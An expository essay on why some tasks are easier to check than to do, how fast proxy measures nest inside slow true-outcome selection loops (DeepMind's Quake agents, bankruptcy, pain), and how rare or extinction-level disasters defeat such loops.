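Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Testing a scientific hypothesis may take years, even if someone proposed it in a minute. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance.

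For Wei, a task is easy to check if it meets five conditions:

1. People agree on what counts as a good answer.
2. Checking one answer takes seconds.
3. Someone can check many answers at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks true quality.
5. The check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

The last condition matters because a pass-or-fail check may not show how to improve. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, for example, a nearly correct string scored no better than a poor one.

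Economists use a related distinction to explain which contracts are possible. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, from Overcoming Bias, points out that people can insure against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can confirm only the rain. So a contract can't easily reward a quality directly if no outsider can check it.

Checking work can also be harder than doing it, especially if someone is trying to defeat the checker. It is easy to write a computer program that obviously stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Checking deliberately obscure programs is therefore harder than writing a clear one.

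Wei's claim is plausible as a rough tendency, but a strict version is harder to defend. Nobody has a scale of checkability on which to test whether the relationship is proportional, and models are improving at work that only experts can judge, such as designing tests for METR. Pre-training teaches many skills without any verifier, and a flawed judge can still improve a model if it favours better answers. Some skills may also carry over from tasks with checkable answers. For instance, a model that has learned to find gaps in proofs may get better at finding them in other arguments. Poor checkability therefore seems to slow training and make its results harder to trust, but it doesn't stop progress.

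### A slow loop around a fast one

For many tasks, the true outcome comes too late or too rarely to learn from directly. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes how nested loops can deal with this. A fast inner loop learns from a plentiful but fallible measure, while a slow outer loop selects on the true outcome and removes learners that did badly by following the inner measure.

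DeepMind used this arrangement in 2018 to train agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. Winning was the true outcome, but one win or loss gave little information about the many decisions in a match, so the agents learned from points for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could collect many points and still lose, perhaps because it ignored its team-mates. To correct this, the training program repeatedly replaced weaker agents in a population of 30 with altered copies of stronger ones. Some alterations changed how many points an agent received for each event, so match results gradually improved the points system too.

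Company managers pursue internal targets, such as the number of daily users, and bankruptcy eventually removes companies whose targets don't lead to profit. Bankruptcy provides only one bit of feedback, but a company can't dispute or redefine it as it can a target.

Pain has a role in both loops. It warns quickly of damage that might eventually kill, though chronic pain shows that the warning can be wrong. Branwen argues that pain is also an outer check on people's plans, because it is too unpleasant to simply dismiss. The surgeon Paul Brand worked for years on gloves and socks that would warn of heat and pressure, for people who couldn't feel pain because of leprosy or diabetes. Patients ignored the warnings. After the developers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it back on. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that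 an inner measure needs some protection from the people it is meant to restrain.

### When the outer loop fails

The outer loop can be too slow to correct the inner one. Large companies may take decades to fail, as the retailer Sears did. A company that can survive 20 years of losses and changes its targets every four years will have used five sets of targets by the time it goes bankrupt, and the bankruptcy won't show which set was at fault.

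Selection between whole cultures is slower still. Branwen doubts that it has refined most customs very much, because cultures rarely die out, their customs keep changing, and most customs have little effect on whether a culture survives. People within a culture can still improve its customs by trial and error, but that improvement comes from a faster process than selection between cultures.

If the true outcome is rare, the loop may favour the wrong habit for a long time. Suppose an earthquake strikes a town about once a century and bankrupts every bakery without insurance. Uninsured bakeries start with 10% of the market, and the money they save lets them grow 5% a year faster than the others. They have 56% of the market after 50 years and 94% after 100. If the earthquake then comes, the town loses nearly all its bakeries. The insured ones survive, so the outer loop has finally favoured the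 right habit, but competition will then start to favour skipping insurance again.

A quiet record provides little protection against this mistake. By the usual 95% standard, 30 years without a disaster can't rule out a risk of nearly 10% a year. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand a year would take about 3,000 quiet years. The town could instead require insurance, which officials can check every year. This check would replace a rare true outcome with a frequent proxy, and its usefulness would depend on whether the insurers could pay after an earthquake.

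A disaster that kills everyone leaves no survivors for the outer loop to select. The risk of such a disaster also distorts the evidence available beforehand. Suppose 1,000 isolated towns each face a 1% annual risk of total destruction, and another 1,000 each face a 5% risk. After 50 years, about 605 of the safer towns and 77 of the more dangerous ones remain, none with a disaster on record. An outsider could compare the risks by counting the destroyed towns, but a resident who knows only their own town's history can't tell which kind of town they live in from that record. Philosophers disagree about how far the resident should treat survival itself as evidence that the risk is low.

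For such disasters, people have to rely on inner measures, such as near misses, small-scale tests and models of how the failure might happen. These may be accurate, but if they are badly wrong about the disaster itself, nobody will be left to correct them.
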